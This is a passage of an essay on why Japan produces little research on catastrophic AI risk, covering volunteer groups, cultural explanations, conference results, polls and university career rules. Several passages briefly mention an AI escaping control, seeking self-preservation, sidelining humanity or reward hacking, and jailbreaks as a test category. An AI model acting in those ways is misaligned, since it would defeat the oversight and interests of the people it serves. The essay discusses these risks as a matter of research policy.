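Student groups in Britain and the United States recruit many people before they start their careers. AI Safety Tokyo mostly reached people who already had careers, and Rogers observed that they cared more about job security than students did. AI Safety Tokyo's *自己紹介* ("self-introduction") names 29 members and honoured guests, and describes only two of them as students. Judging by their names, which are a rough guide to background, only about four of the 29 are Japanese. The list also includes Costigan and Nagai, so the seminar and EA Japan drew partly on the same small set of people.

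The group found 54 more people over the next year or so, 16 of whom came more than once. That was a return rate of 30%, down from 60%, though the later arrivals had had less time to come back. Average attendance was still 7. Rogers moved back to Britain in late 2024, and others kept the group going and were holding monthly seminars by 2025. Members also attended several J-AISI events.

### One organiser or ChatGPT?

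Some of the growth of AI safety in Japan would surely have happened without Rogers, and he refused full credit for it. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months before the first seminar, and interest in AI rose everywhere in 2023. The Japan Alignment Conference took place that March, and other researchers organised a session on alignment at an artificial-life conference in July. Nagai taught alignment online in Japanese.

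A software engineer in Tokyo could begin to worry about AI in 2023 because of ChatGPT alone, but for that engineer to spend ten evenings discussing research papers with the same people, somebody had to book the room and choose the reading. Both ChatGPT and the seminar probably influenced the four people Rogers counted, though only some of them had changed their work by then. The seminar probably mattered more to the people who came most often than to the 21 who came once.

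Taiwan's experience is useful because it came before ChatGPT. Effective altruists there held regular reading groups at a peak in 2017, but the meetings stopped after leaders and other organisers moved abroad to study or work, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. In the comments on *Number of EAs per capita by country*, Richard Annilo, an organiser in Estonia, attributed the country's unusually high number of effective altruists to a few active early organisers and the luck of being a small country. He did not think they had done anything very different from groups elsewhere. Organisers may overestimate their own influence, and a few people can greatly change the figures for a country as small as Estonia. Still, the activity in all three places depended heavily on a few individuals, which makes it more believable that Japan lost potential researchers because nobody had started a regular group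 sooner.

The movement's weakness also fits the growth since 2023 better than the language barrier does. The number of seminars, organisers and translations rose from almost nothing without any sudden improvement in Japanese people's English.

### Did the movement's weakness have causes of its own?

Even if all this is true, the lack of a movement may not be a separate explanation from the language barrier. Effective altruists wrote mostly in English, so perhaps the language barrier kept the movement out of Japan, and the movement's absence then kept people out of the field. If so, listing both as independent causes would count one obstacle twice. Elsey and Moss suggest that English-speaking countries adopted the movement early because its material was in English. EA Japan also blamed language, and said that most Japanese people are uncomfortable discussing complex topics in English. When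 its *Discussion Group* met in Tokyo to talk about an essay on empathy, the hosts offered to split the participants by language or help with interpreting.

Career rules could work the same way. A recent graduate in California can spend six months on a fellowship and look for a job afterwards. If a gap like that would ruin a career in Japan, fewer students will join a group whose main advice is to take such risks, and the group will stay small however good its organiser is.

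Language can't fully explain why effective altruism was weak in Japan, however. A commenter on the per-head figures used the 2022 survey of effective altruists to calculate that the English-speaking countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had 4.03 respondents per million people, while the other members had 2.96. The published data left out countries with few respondents, so the second figure may be too high. But if it is even roughly right, English-speaking countries had only about a third more effective altruists per head than other OECD members. At 2.96 per million, Japan would have had about 365 respondents. Its real number must have been far lower, so either the language barrier was unusually high in Japan or there was some other cause as well.

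Effective altruism may also have stayed out of Japan partly by choice. Some years before EA Japan's translations, some effective altruists argued that the movement should not hurry into new languages. They feared that a bad first impression would be nearly impossible to correct, as in English, where many people still believed that 80,000 Hours mainly wanted them to earn money and give it away. They also pointed out that few people understood both the ideas and the local culture well enough to translate well, and that many of the English texts were already out of date. They advised waiting longest with the most distant languages, including Japanese, Chinese, Russian and Arabic. They thought organisers should talk to promising individuals and put off written materials until a country had around 100 committed people.

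Others in the movement disagreed. Small groups wanted texts in their own language for internal discussion rather than mass publicity, and a Czech organiser cited the Czech group's history as a sign that the delay might not be worthwhile. The main proponent of waiting later became more favourable to expansion, but still wanted a capable local team in place first. It is unclear whether the original advice affected any decision about Japan. If it did, the movement was weak there partly because its leaders had made Japan a low priority for expansion, and not only because of English or career rules.

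EA Japan ended up translating the whole handbook with about seven core members. AI Safety Tokyo came closer to the recommended order, since Rogers began with personal invitations and the group had met about 100 people by 2025. Many of its regular members then wanted careers in AI safety but could not find good opportunities in Japan.

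## Do Japanese researchers see the risk differently?

The regulars at AI Safety Tokyo wanted to work on AI risk, but they were only a few dozen people in a country with a large research workforce. Perhaps most of their colleagues had heard the arguments about catastrophe and were not worried. That could explain why Japan's gap is widest in research on catastrophic risk.

### Friendly robots and silent juniors

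Yamakawa, the ALIGN director, proposed eight reasons for Japan's passivity in an answer to Kadoi's question on LessWrong. Four were cultural. In his view, polytheism and AI-friendly anime encourage people to see AI as a partner, so they underestimate the danger. People hold back dissent out of *sontaku*, the habit of guessing what a superior wants and acting on it. They would rather discuss a specific situation, such as a proposed regulation, than an abstract possibility. And "agile governance", the policy of adjusting rules as technology changes, delays measures against long-term risks.

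His other reasons were ignorance of how soon human-level AI might arrive, the difficulty of believing in such an enormous risk, the language barrier, and foreigners' low expectations of Japan. Yamakawa offered no evidence for any of the eight reasons. But he joined Fujitsu's laboratories in 1992 and later served as chief editor of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, so he knows the people he describes.

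The friendly-robot theory has other supporters. Hiroki Habuka, a specialist in Japanese AI policy, told the Washington think tank CSIS in *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* that Japan has a robot-friendly culture. He linked it to manga and animation, and perhaps to old animist beliefs that spirits live in animals, trees and stones. A reader commenting on Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, the organisers' account of the 2023 conference, recalled that early users of industrial robots held Shinto ceremonies to welcome a new machine to the team. The reader added that many of Osamu Tezuka's Astro Boy stories are about civil rights for robots, and that rogue machines play little part in them.

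Popular fiction is a poor guide to what researchers do, though it may well affect which futures feel natural. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, but for decades afterwards hardly any Americans became AI safety researchers. Astro Boy and Shinto also don't explain why the Japanese field began to grow in 2023, since neither had changed.

*Sontaku* is harder to test. If it matters, junior researchers should express more worry in private than in front of their professors, and an anonymous survey of a few laboratories could test this. *Sontaku* should also weaken once senior people speak openly about the risk, as Yamakawa and Takahashi have done.

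### Abstract and concrete arguments

Harold Godsoe, a New York lawyer who had lived in Tokyo for twelve years and helped found AI Safety Tokyo, suggested in the same discussion that the problem was how people presented the risk. The usual argument goes from general premises to a narrow conclusion, for example that one specific disaster has a very small probability and therefore needs urgent prevention. Godsoe thought that people who reason from context find this hard to follow, and would more readily accept that AI is very likely to disrupt society and that someone should urgently find out how. He argued that if the case for existential risk is sound, both presentations should lead to similar actions.

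Godsoe called this a developing hunch and said it needed much more support. He also thought most of the world might reason as Japan does. If so, his theory helps explain why the field began in a small, unusually abstract-minded community, but not why Japan lags behind other countries. Japanese researchers also are not averse to abstraction in general, since Watanabe's singular learning theory is among the most abstract work in machine learning.

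Still, the advice that follows from the hunch seems sensible. Another participant in the discussion was struck that none of the people he had talked to about AI safety over a weekend had ever built or run a safety-critical system, such as an aircraft or a nuclear plant. Japan has many engineers with that experience. They might be more interested in how operators could lose control of an AI system than in whether a superintelligence would try to escape it.

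Godsoe and Yamakawa disagree about agile governance, which Godsoe considered wiser than the European Union's approach of legislating against specific problems. A flexible policy lets regulators respond quickly to harm that has already happened. This suits risks that arrive gradually, because regulators have time to learn, but it would do little about a first failure that nobody could reverse.

### A weekend in Tokyo

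The most direct evidence on researchers' attitudes comes from the Japan Alignment Conference, which Conjecture and Araya held in Tokyo on 11 and 12 March 2023. A grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which has its roots in effective altruism, covered the event's costs and some participants' travel. According to Conjecture and Araya's *Event details* (2023), AI safety research in Japan and the West had developed mostly independently, and the hosts wanted to bring the two together. They planned for 30 to 40 people, but 65 took part, of whom 27 came from Japan, 21 came from the West and 17 joined online. The organisers had to turn several others away.

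Araya invited the Japanese participants, and Conjecture invited the Western ones. *JAC2023 Agenda* (2023) lists an opening talk by Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, followed by a discussion of AI safety in Japan and the West between Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who funds work on AI risk, and Ryota Kanai, the head of Araya. After an introduction to alignment and a half-hour overview of Japanese safety research, participants split into groups of five to ask about anything they had not understood. In the afternoon, Leahy and Yudkowsky took questions, and larger groups discussed interpretability, the philosophy of alignment, applications and governance. The second morning was for participants' own short talks, and the afternoon was for research proposals, careers and funding.

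Afterwards Conjecture surveyed the participants. Of those who replied, 91% would recommend the conference to a friend, and nearly all respondents from Japan felt they knew more about alignment than before. Asked how the event had affected their thinking, most respondents expressed urgency and concern and wanted to direct their research towards the problem. Western participants tended to find the event less useful, and one said it had not helped at all.

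The organisers also ran into difficulties. Everyone spoke English, but some were less comfortable with it than others, and the introductory talk was too fast and too technical. Participants often remarked that "alignment" translates poorly into Japanese, which made it harder to understand what a misaligned system would be. The two sides also began with different assumptions about what AI is, which Conjecture called an ontology barrier. In Conjecture's view, ideas inspired by Buddhism and Shinto led some Japanese participants to expect that a superintelligence would be conscious and aligned by default. A senior researcher from RIKEN thought that humans clearly could not control a superintelligence but might be able to live alongside one.

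### Who changed their minds?

The survey is weak evidence that Japanese researchers were unconcerned because nobody had explained the problem to them, and that two days were enough to change that. Conjecture's report doesn't say how many people responded. The organisers asked for opinions only after the event, so there is no record of how worried participants were when they arrived. The majority who felt urgency may also include Westerners, many of whom already worked on the problem. Participants were also likely to answer politely, because the organisers had just paid for their weekend.

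The Japanese guests were not typical researchers either, since they had agreed to spend a weekend discussing alignment in English. Araya had invited people from RIKEN, Keio University, the University of Tokyo and Yamakawa's Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, and by 2024 most of ALIGN's directors had posts at one of these institutions or at Araya. The conference drew on the part of Japanese AI research most likely to be receptive to the topic, so its results can't show how a typical Japanese computer scientist would react.

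Self-selection can explain why the guests were open to the arguments, but not why nearly all of them still had much to learn. Even in this unusually interested group, people had not come across the main ideas in a form they could use, so lack of exposure seems to have been a real obstacle, at least for them.

They may also be the people who matter most, because Japan's whole field had only about 60 unpaid researchers in 2026 and could grow much larger without persuading the average scientist. Conjecture's median hope for the event was to meet two or three sharp researchers eager to work on alignment. Soon afterward, it was discussing projects with two researchers, and Araya had hired at least one person to work on alignment full-time. Nearly 150 people had joined a new Slack channel, and some participants had begun translating texts.

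At the closing sessions, though, some participants still did not know where to look for funding. Conjecture wondered whether the event had started a lasting research community or only some conversations among bright students and companies. By 2026 there were far more conversations and some research, but almost nobody had a salary for doing it, and a change of attitude alone could not provide one.

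### What the polls measure

Opinion polls can test the claim that Japanese culture makes people optimistic about AI, although they cover ordinary citizens rather than researchers. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The survey asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

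| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Have heard a lot about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 53% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 51% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 21% |
| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| Median of 25 countries | 34% | 42% | 16% | 34% |

Japanese people were less worried than Americans or Britons, as the cultural theory predicts. But the share who were mainly excited was exactly the median, and Japan's answers were almost the same as Germany's. Germany has no Shinto tradition, and Astro Boy was not central to childhood there, so a level of worry like Japan's can arise without a specifically Japanese cause.

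Other data fit the picture of a robot-loving nation even less well. Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* (2026) discusses a 2024 Ipsos survey that included about 1,000 respondents in Japan. It describes their answers as strikingly pessimistic, with few expecting AI to improve their lives or society. The article suggests three causes: gloom about the economy, distrust of the government and companies that promote AI, and little experience of using it. In the newest round, Ipsos (2026) found that 83% of people in China and 74% in South Korea were excited about AI, while Australians were mostly nervous. Ipsos described Japan as fitting neither group.

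The two surveys need not conflict, because people can expect little from AI without fearing it. Someone who thinks AI is a disappointing office tool will expect few benefits from it and see little chance of catastrophe. That attitude would reduce interest in catastrophic risk, but it is nearly the opposite of trusting AI as a friend.

In Japan, 53% of adults had heard a lot about AI, the highest figure in the survey, and among those under 35 it was 77%. Hearing about AI doesn't necessarily make people worry. In many countries, according to Pew Research Center (2025), people who have heard a lot about it are more likely to be mainly excited. If low awareness matters, people must be unaware of something more specific, such as how capable the best systems have become or why anyone thinks they could escape control. The first is plausible because people in Japan use AI relatively little. The Sasakawa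 article cites OECD figures in which about 19% of Japanese employees used AI at work, compared with 30% to 55% in the other countries with comparable data.

A modest difference in average worry could still have a large effect on the number of researchers, because people who change careers over AI risk are far more worried than average. If worry followed a bell curve with the same spread in both countries, the gap between 50% in the United States and 28% in Japan would mean that a level of worry found in one American in 1,000 would be found in only about one Japanese person in 8,000. This eightfold difference is close to the sevenfold difference between Japan's shares of broad safety and catastrophic risk research.

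This calculation is only an illustration, and the poll asked about daily life, not extinction. Some of the 55% of Japanese respondents in the middle may also be people who avoid extreme answers. The same calculation predicts nearly as large a shortage in Germany, so if Germany has much more of this research per person, low public worry can't be the main cause of the shortage in Japan.

### How worried are AI researchers?

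AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about the risk since 2016 and published its fourth round in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the group wrote in December 2024 to nearly 20,000 addresses of people who had published at leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. They gave an average chance of 18.3%, and a median of 10%, that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In the previous round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers and found a median of 5%.

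These figures combine all countries, so they can't show whether Japanese researchers differ. Even a national breakdown might not help much. If Japan's share of the respondents matched its 1.7% share of articles on broad AI safety, the survey would include about 27 Japanese researchers. A percentage based on 27 people has a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points. A useful comparison would need a separate survey of several hundred Japanese researchers.

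The worldwide results weaken the idea that a country mainly needs worried researchers. About half the respondents gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance, yet only about 2% of the world's AI articles concern safety, even broadly defined. Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer the survey, but that could hardly explain such a wide gap. Most people who think the risk is serious continue their previous work. Japanese researchers could be as worried as everyone else and still produce very little research on catastrophic risk if fewer of them had a way to act on their concern.

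### Coexistence as a response to danger

Some of the Japanese researchers who talk most about living with AI are worried about its risks. *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, which began in Japan, warns of a growing risk of uncontrollable AI and argues that humans are reaching the limits of their ability to control it. It calls for preparing early so that different forms of intelligence can live together. *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* summarises a talk in which Yamakawa warned that a superintelligence might betray humanity by sidelining it to reach its own goals. He considered superintelligence unavoidable and hard to control, and concluded that a mutually beneficial relationship was humanity's most promising path.

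Yamakawa therefore blames Japan's passivity on an expectation of coexistence while also recommending coexistence as a strategy. These positions are consistent because assuming that AI will be friendly removes the reason to study the risk, whereas expecting control to fail eventually makes it urgent to find out what would make a superintelligence treat humans well. The RIKEN researcher at the conference, who thought control was obviously impossible, might have seen that as a reason to do such research or might have assumed that AI would be friendly.

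In *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*, Yamakawa (2025) accepts the standard argument that an advanced AI may seek self-preservation because survival helps with almost any goal. He suggests that under certain conditions such systems might still converge on benevolent values. The proposal offers little protection unless someone can identify those conditions and bring them about before the systems become too powerful to correct. Critics who doubt that this is possible disagree with Yamakawa about the remedy, but they agree with him that the danger is real.

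An English-speaking funder who searches for the word "alignment" may miss Japanese proposals about symbiosis with AI or dismiss them as mysticism. Kadoi shared the expectation, visible in some science-fiction animation, that humans could build a close relationship with AI and robots, but also plainly worried about existential risk. Such proposals probably make Japan's field a little larger than its critics think, but there are too few to close a sevenfold gap.

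### The case for present harms

Other researchers accept that AI could be dangerous but have good reasons to work on something else. In June 2024, Takahashi observed that discussion centred on immediate risks and called Japan's neglect of long-term risks a missed opportunity, but a Japanese researcher could defend that choice.

Present harms have identifiable victims. The Sasakawa article describes artists' objections to Japanese law letting companies train AI on copyrighted work, and the spread of sexual deepfakes made without consent. Researchers can measure such harms, try a remedy and find out within a year or two whether it worked. Nobody can yet check an estimate of the chance of human extinction, and even experts' forecasts about AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median forecast was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more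 cheaply than humans, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation.

*Make the Robot Your Colleague, Not Overlord*, an NDTV column on Yamakawa's proposals, argued that some of the industry's talk of distant scenarios is meant to distract from job losses, copyright claims and broken climate promises.

These are good reasons for most AI safety researchers to work on present harms, but weaker reasons for almost nobody to work on catastrophe. Paying 50 people to study loss of control would take very little away from research on deepfakes, and a society can't learn by trial and error from a disaster it doesn't survive. The suspicion about motives also applies poorly to Japan, where those who warn of catastrophe are mostly volunteers and academics with no frontier AI product to protect.

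Critics in Britain and the United States also make the case for focusing on present harms. If Japanese researchers had accepted it more often than others, they would probably have produced an unusually large amount of work on fairness, robustness and similar problems. ETO's broad count may miss some of that work, but Japan's share of the count is modest, and it gives no sign that many researchers there weighed catastrophic risk and chose problems they considered more urgent.

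## Do university hiring and career rules keep academics from taking up the subject?

A Japanese academic who worries about loss of control needs a job that lets them study it. Universities and national institutes are the obvious employers, because hardly any of the volunteer groups can pay a salary. But there may be no professor to supervise the subject, no advertised post in it and no grant programme that covers it. Junior staff on short contracts may also prefer a topic that is safer for their careers.

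### One professor, one subject

A traditional koza (chair) had one full professor, and its associate professor and one or two assistants normally worked on that professor's subject. The state funded national universities partly by their number of koza, so universities often couldn't add a new subject until they gained a chair or a professor retired. Leading universities also filled many posts with their own former students, so a doctoral student whose supervisor agreed to a thesis on AI catastrophe might still have needed that supervisor's support years later to get a job.

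Since 2007 the law has not required associate professors to assist a full professor, and universities have been free to drop the koza. In the *科学技術・イノベーション基本計画* (2026), the 7th Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan, the government promises to replace hierarchical laboratories with flat ones and to move universities and large companies away from promotion by seniority. This suggests that old habits survived the 2007 reform in some laboratories, but it doesn't show how many professors still control their juniors' topics.

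The most direct evidence of a shortage of supervisors comes from AI Safety Tokyo. In an update after its 2025 conference, the group asked anyone working at a Japanese university to get in touch if they were interested in supervising new doctoral students on safety. On its website, the group compares its seminar to the introductory safety course that "your university doesn't offer yet".

The appeal shows that the organisers wanted more supervisors than they knew of, but not that professors had turned students away or that the koza system was the reason. In the same list, the organisers also sought help from companies that wanted to hire someone for AI compliance and from multinationals with an office in Tokyo. Most members were also mid-career, and a doctorate would cost them several years of normal pay even if a professor agreed to supervise them.

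At least one suitable supervisor now works at the University of Tokyo. In *Join our group at UTokyo!*, Ishida invites doctoral students interested in alignment, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check) and reward hacking (where a system scores well in training without doing what its designers wanted). His group has one postdoctoral researcher, two doctoral students, a master's student and an assistant. He has no funded postdoctoral post to offer but welcomes people with their own fellowships. He supervises some of his younger students jointly with Masashi Sugiyama, who also leads a team at RIKEN, so an established professor can help a new subject as well as block it.

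People in the field seldom complain about universities. The four bottlenecks Koskinen names are funding, retention, public awareness and the difficulty of getting help from J-AISI. Ajay blames the lack of a national strategy and of a clear career path for researchers who move to Japan. However, both work outside universities and might never meet a student whose professor rejected the topic.

### Contracts that end

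Young academics in Japan have lost much of the security that the koza system once gave them in return for obedience. The number of permanent full-time academics under 40 at national universities fell from 10,888 in 2007 to 4,663 in 2023, according to *新しい時代の科学技術人材に関する基本政策（案）* (2026), a draft policy on scientific careers from a committee of MEXT, the education and science ministry. The Cabinet Office's *研究人材等の動向* (2023) gives a total of 14,278 academics aged 25 to 39 at these universities in 2019. If that total had barely changed by 2023, about two-thirds of academics in this age group were on fixed terms that year.

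A labour law that took effect in 2013 gave workers on fixed-term contracts the right to request permanent employment after five years. The government later extended the wait to ten years for many researchers, as The Scientist's *Many Japanese Scientists' Jobs at Risk from Labor Law Loophole* explains. The law was meant to protect these workers, but it also gave employers a reason to let them go just before they qualified.

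RIKEN became the best-known case. In September 2022, RIKEN (2022) said that the contracts of 203 employees under the ten-year rule would expire at the end of March 2023 because their projects were ending. Another 177 people worked in 42 laboratories that were about to close, which brought the total to 380, although some may have found other posts. Japan Press Weekly, a Communist Party publication that took the union's side, blamed a ten-year cap in RIKEN's own work rules and warned that more than 2,100 people could eventually lose their jobs.

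The 42 closures show that a researcher's job can depend on the head of a laboratory even without a koza. When a laboratory closed, an average of about four people were due to lose their contracts along with it. A junior researcher whose contract depends on the laboratory has good reason to work on something the head can use in the next grant application.

Employers have handled the ten-year rule differently. The Science Council of Japan (2022) noted that some institutions had given everyone permanent contracts. An official 2023 survey, reported by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), found 19,047 people under the rule, more than half of them at private universities. Of the institutions that employed them, 68.7% limited renewals or total years of service, and half had their own system for making people permanent.

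RIKEN still hires on short terms. RIKEN's *[Female only] Seeking a few Postdoctoral Researchers (25-1439)* (2025) offers a one-year contract, renewable for up to five years, with a review around the third year. RIKEN's *Seeking Postdoctoral Researcher, Research & Development Scientist or Technical Staff I (25-3343)* (2026) offers a similar one-year contract, renewable until March 2030 at the latest. Neither post is long enough to reach the ten-year mark without another appointment. RIKEN also has a few longer openings. RIKEN (2023) announced a scheme under which it can appoint three early-career team leaders a year and support their laboratories for seven years.

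An academic who is reviewed in the third year needs publications by then. The MEXT draft cites the concern that less research time and more competitive funding push researchers towards short-term themes. This pressure would discourage a long study of how governments might lose control of AI. Such a study also has no obvious journal and perhaps no Japanese referee. The pressure would do little to discourage technical alignment research, where a team can often finish a conference paper in less than a year.

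Fixed terms can even help a new subject, because a university can create a temporary post without waiting for a professor to retire. Arisa Ema, who studies the benefits and risks of AI, co-founded a study group on AI and society in 2014. The World Economic Forum's *Arisa Ema* lists her as a project assistant professor at the University of Tokyo, a post that universities usually fund from a particular project. Short contracts are also more secure than most alternatives in AI safety. According to Koskinen, most research grants that people in Japan won in past years covered only 6 to 12 months.

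### Few doctorates and few moves

Official statistics suggest that it is hard to start anything new in Japan's university system. In the table, the row on permanent posts comes from the MEXT draft, the row on age from the Cabinet Office, and the rest from the 7th Basic Plan.

| Indicator | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent academics under 40 at national universities | 10,888 (2007) | 4,663 (2023) |
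| Share of full-time academics aged 25–39 | 29.4% (2001) | 22.0% (2019) |
| New doctorates per million people | 120 (2018) | 123 (2022) |
| Share of academics' working time spent on research | 32.9% (2017) | 32.2% (2022) |
| Researchers sent abroad for any length of time | 177,821 (2018) | 110,236 (2023) |

Some of the fall in the share of young academics reflects the ageing of Japan's whole workforce. The share of people aged 25 to 39 in the labour force over 25 fell from 36.4% in 2001 to 28.7% in 2019, a slightly larger drop than in universities. Between 1986 and 2001, however, universities aged much faster than the workforce. NISTEP, a research institute under MEXT, concludes in *科学技術指標 2024* that academics are ageing even after allowing for the population. National universities lost nearly 6,000 academics under 40 between 2001 and 2019, while private universities gained almost 3,000.

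Japan produces about a third as many new doctorates per head as Britain, Germany, South Korea or the United States. The number of people starting a doctorate had mostly declined since 2003, but in 2023 it rose by 4.4% to about 15,000, and by 8.8% in engineering, according to the science-news site Keguan Japan (2024). Senior researchers and managers surveyed by NISTEP still called the number of able entrants seriously inadequate, and most often blamed the difficulty of foreseeing a career after the degree (Keguan Japan, 2025).

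A shortage of doctoral students would reduce Japan's output in all fields, but it can't have kept a field this small from growing. If 20 people a year began a doctorate on catastrophic AI risk, they would be about one in 750 new doctoral students.

Low mobility between companies and universities may matter more. The MEXT draft reports that 6.0% of the researchers who moved into universities in 2023 came from companies and 40.2% from other universities. Universities supplied only 1.1% of the researchers who moved into companies. An engineer at a Tokyo technology firm who wanted to research alignment at a university would be making an unusual move, even leaving aside pay and job security.

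Long stays abroad are also rare. MEXT (2026) counts 3,623 Japanese researchers on such stays in 2023. The number has fallen since 2018, though some of the fall may be temporary because the pandemic disrupted travel for several years. A year in Berkeley or Oxford would make it easy to meet people who work on catastrophic risk, but only if the visitor or host was already curious about it.

### A session organised by students

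Professors and short contracts have not kept out every unfamiliar subject. The neighbouring subject of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that looks for causal structure, entered Japanese universities quickly. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) gave it its own session at the national conference in May 2025. According to JSAI's *Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the organisers were Ryota Takatsuki of ALIGN and the University of Tokyo, Gouki Minegishi of the same university, Yosuke Miyanishi of the internet company CyberAgent, and Yu Takagi of the National Institute of Informatics (NII).

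Minegishi only began his doctorate in 2025. He says in *解釈可能性で切り拓く信頼できるAIの設計論* (Minegishi, 2026) that he planned the session, has had several papers accepted at international conferences and has done joint research with Google DeepMind. A public programme for training AI specialists supports him. He belongs to the University of Tokyo's Matsuo laboratory, one of the best-known AI groups in the country, so his freedom may not be typical. Still, he was able to promote a new subject at the main national conference while a doctoral student.

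The session was fairly close to catastrophic risk. The summary of the opening talk gave AI safety and reliability as reasons for the growing interest in interpretability, and its keywords included AI alignment. Interpretability tools can also serve other purposes, though. All five talks had at least one author from the University of Tokyo (JSAI, 2025), and Kanai of Araya co-wrote one with Takatsuki. The session therefore shows that researchers at one university and its partners worked on the subject, but it doesn't show that the subject had spread across the country.

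Yusuke Hayashi of ALIGN and researchers from the University of Tokyo, Araya and RIKEN were among the organisers of another session in June 2026. JSAI (2026) lists five talks, only one of which has AI safety in its title. That talk is a study of how the society's journal has discussed the subject. The others cover topics such as social learning among language-model agents.

### The model that listed murder methods

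AI safety became a research subject at NII because the institute's own language model gave harmful answers. Sekine (2025) recalls in *Building Safety on Japanese LLM* that the team asked its new model for methods of brutal murder in January 2024, and it listed ten. The team wrote examples of careful answers and trained the model on them, and by May it refused to answer. The set grew to 1,800 examples in 56 categories of risk, and the team has translated part of it into ten languages for safety institutes abroad.

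Satoshi Sekine now leads NII's working group on AI safety. More than 80 people from different organisations have joined its effort to build a shared test of safety and security, which they hope to finish by spring 2027. This work could start without waiting for a generation of professors to retire. Sekine had worked on language technology for more than 30 years, and AI safety was close enough to that field for him to take it up at once.

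The working group deals less with catastrophic risk than its name suggests. Its planned test covers bias, leaks of private information, illegal uses, misinformation, jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's refusals), security, AI agents and robots. Work on jailbreaks and illegal uses could help stop people using a model to make a weapon. The test has no category for loss of control, though the part on agents could later include it.

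Other national institutes show a similar pattern. A separate NII group studies the inside of language models. Oseki (2025) describes the group's use of sparse autoencoders, which break up a network's internal activity into simpler features, and its work on unlearning, which removes things a model has learned. RIKEN AIP (2026) presents related work on how models develop bilingual abilities and how to correct their false beliefs. A project at AIST, a national institute for industrial technology, covers safety evaluation and standards for AI products. AIST passes part of the work on to four universities, with money from a government agency that funds industrial research.

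### A grant programme that mentions loss of control

Japanese science funding now has a place for the subject. JST's *Symbiotic AI Interdisciplinary System* describes a research area launched in 2025 within CREST, a programme that funds teams of established researchers. One of its stated concerns is that the disorderly growth of advanced AI could lead to unexpected behaviour and "loss of human control". Sekine is one of the area's advisers.

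The research CREST asks for is less alarming. Teams are expected to study what people and AI need to live and develop together safely, build technology that lets different AI systems cooperate, and test the results in virtual and real settings. A professor could probably fit a project on keeping control of many cooperating agents into the programme, but another could win funding for helpful office robots. CREST also does little for researchers without a university or institute behind them.

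| Group or programme | Subject | Link to catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ishida's group | alignment, oversight, reward hacking, evaluation | direct |
| JSAI session of 2025 | the inside of neural networks | useful methods, with safety as one motive |
| NII group on model internals | features, unlearning | useful methods |
| NII working group on AI safety | harmful answers, bias, jailbreaks, agents | some kinds of misuse |
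| AIST project | product evaluation and standards | slight |
| JST's CREST area | cooperation between people and AI systems | loss of control among the stated concerns |

### Do the rules slow every new subject equally?

Japanese science is slow to enter new fields in general. The MEXT draft notes that Japan takes part in fewer internationally prominent and interdisciplinary research areas than the United States, Britain, Germany or China. If university rules caused the same delay in every new field, they would help explain why Japan's share of broad AI safety research is modest, but not why its share of catastrophic risk research is only one-seventh as large.

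The delay varies by subject, and some subjects got in within a year or two. Interpretability research produces ordinary machine-learning papers, which a supervisor can judge and a hiring committee can count. Harmful answers were a practical problem for a laboratory that MEXT was already funding to work on the "transparency and reliability" of generative AI. When the main arguments about loss of control were appearing on web forums, research on it had neither ordinary machine-learning papers nor a funded project it fitted into, and much of the policy work still has neither. Technical research on oversight or reward hacking now produces such papers, so it could presumably enter universities the same way interpretability did.

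A shortage of supervisors can also sustain itself. If no professor works on the subject, no doctoral students are trained in it, and there is no one to become a professor ten years later. This could turn a small initial lack of interest into a large gap, and it is probably the best argument that university rules matter more for catastrophic risk than for other topics. But the rules would then be widening a gap that had another cause, perhaps that so few academics had come across the arguments.

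Universities were also not the field's main employers abroad. Most of the people in McAleese's worldwide count work at organisations that specialise in AI safety, though the count probably misses many academics. Rigid university rules would have held the field back less in Japan if non-profits there had been able to hire. Because they could not, much of the discussion has come from the few academics with secure posts, such as Takahashi and Yamakawa.

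The growth since 2023 fits this account, because most of the new researchers were volunteers who didn't need a professor's permission. Students and academics working inside universities mostly chose topics their departments already knew how to judge.

### What the 7th Basic Plan would change

The government's 7th Basic Plan, adopted on 27 March 2026, covers fiscal years 2026 to 2030. In it, the government promises less hierarchical laboratories, more stable posts for young researchers and wider use of the tenure track, in which a university sets out in advance how someone on a fixed-term contract can become permanent. The plan would also greatly expand Kakenhi, the main public grant for academic research, and change how reviewers judge applications so that money does not stay in the same disciplines. Its target for long stays abroad is 30,000 over five years, or 6,000 a year, about two-thirds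 more than in 2023. Under its 2026 graduate-school budget, MEXT also asks the universities it supports to review how they supervise research, from the choice of a problem to publication.

Less hierarchical laboratories and more flexible grants would help young academics who already want to study catastrophic risk. More permanent posts could also help, because researchers with job security can more safely take up an unpopular topic. But if departments fill those posts with specialists in established subjects, they will have fewer openings for new ones.

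The government may also not do all it promises. Under the previous plan, it hoped companies would hire 2,150 people with science and engineering doctorates in 2025, but the figure had reached only 1,363 by 2022. Public and private research spending totaled 86.3 trillion yen in the first four years of that plan, against a five-year target of 120 trillion. The Nation (2026) reports that the new target is 180 trillion.

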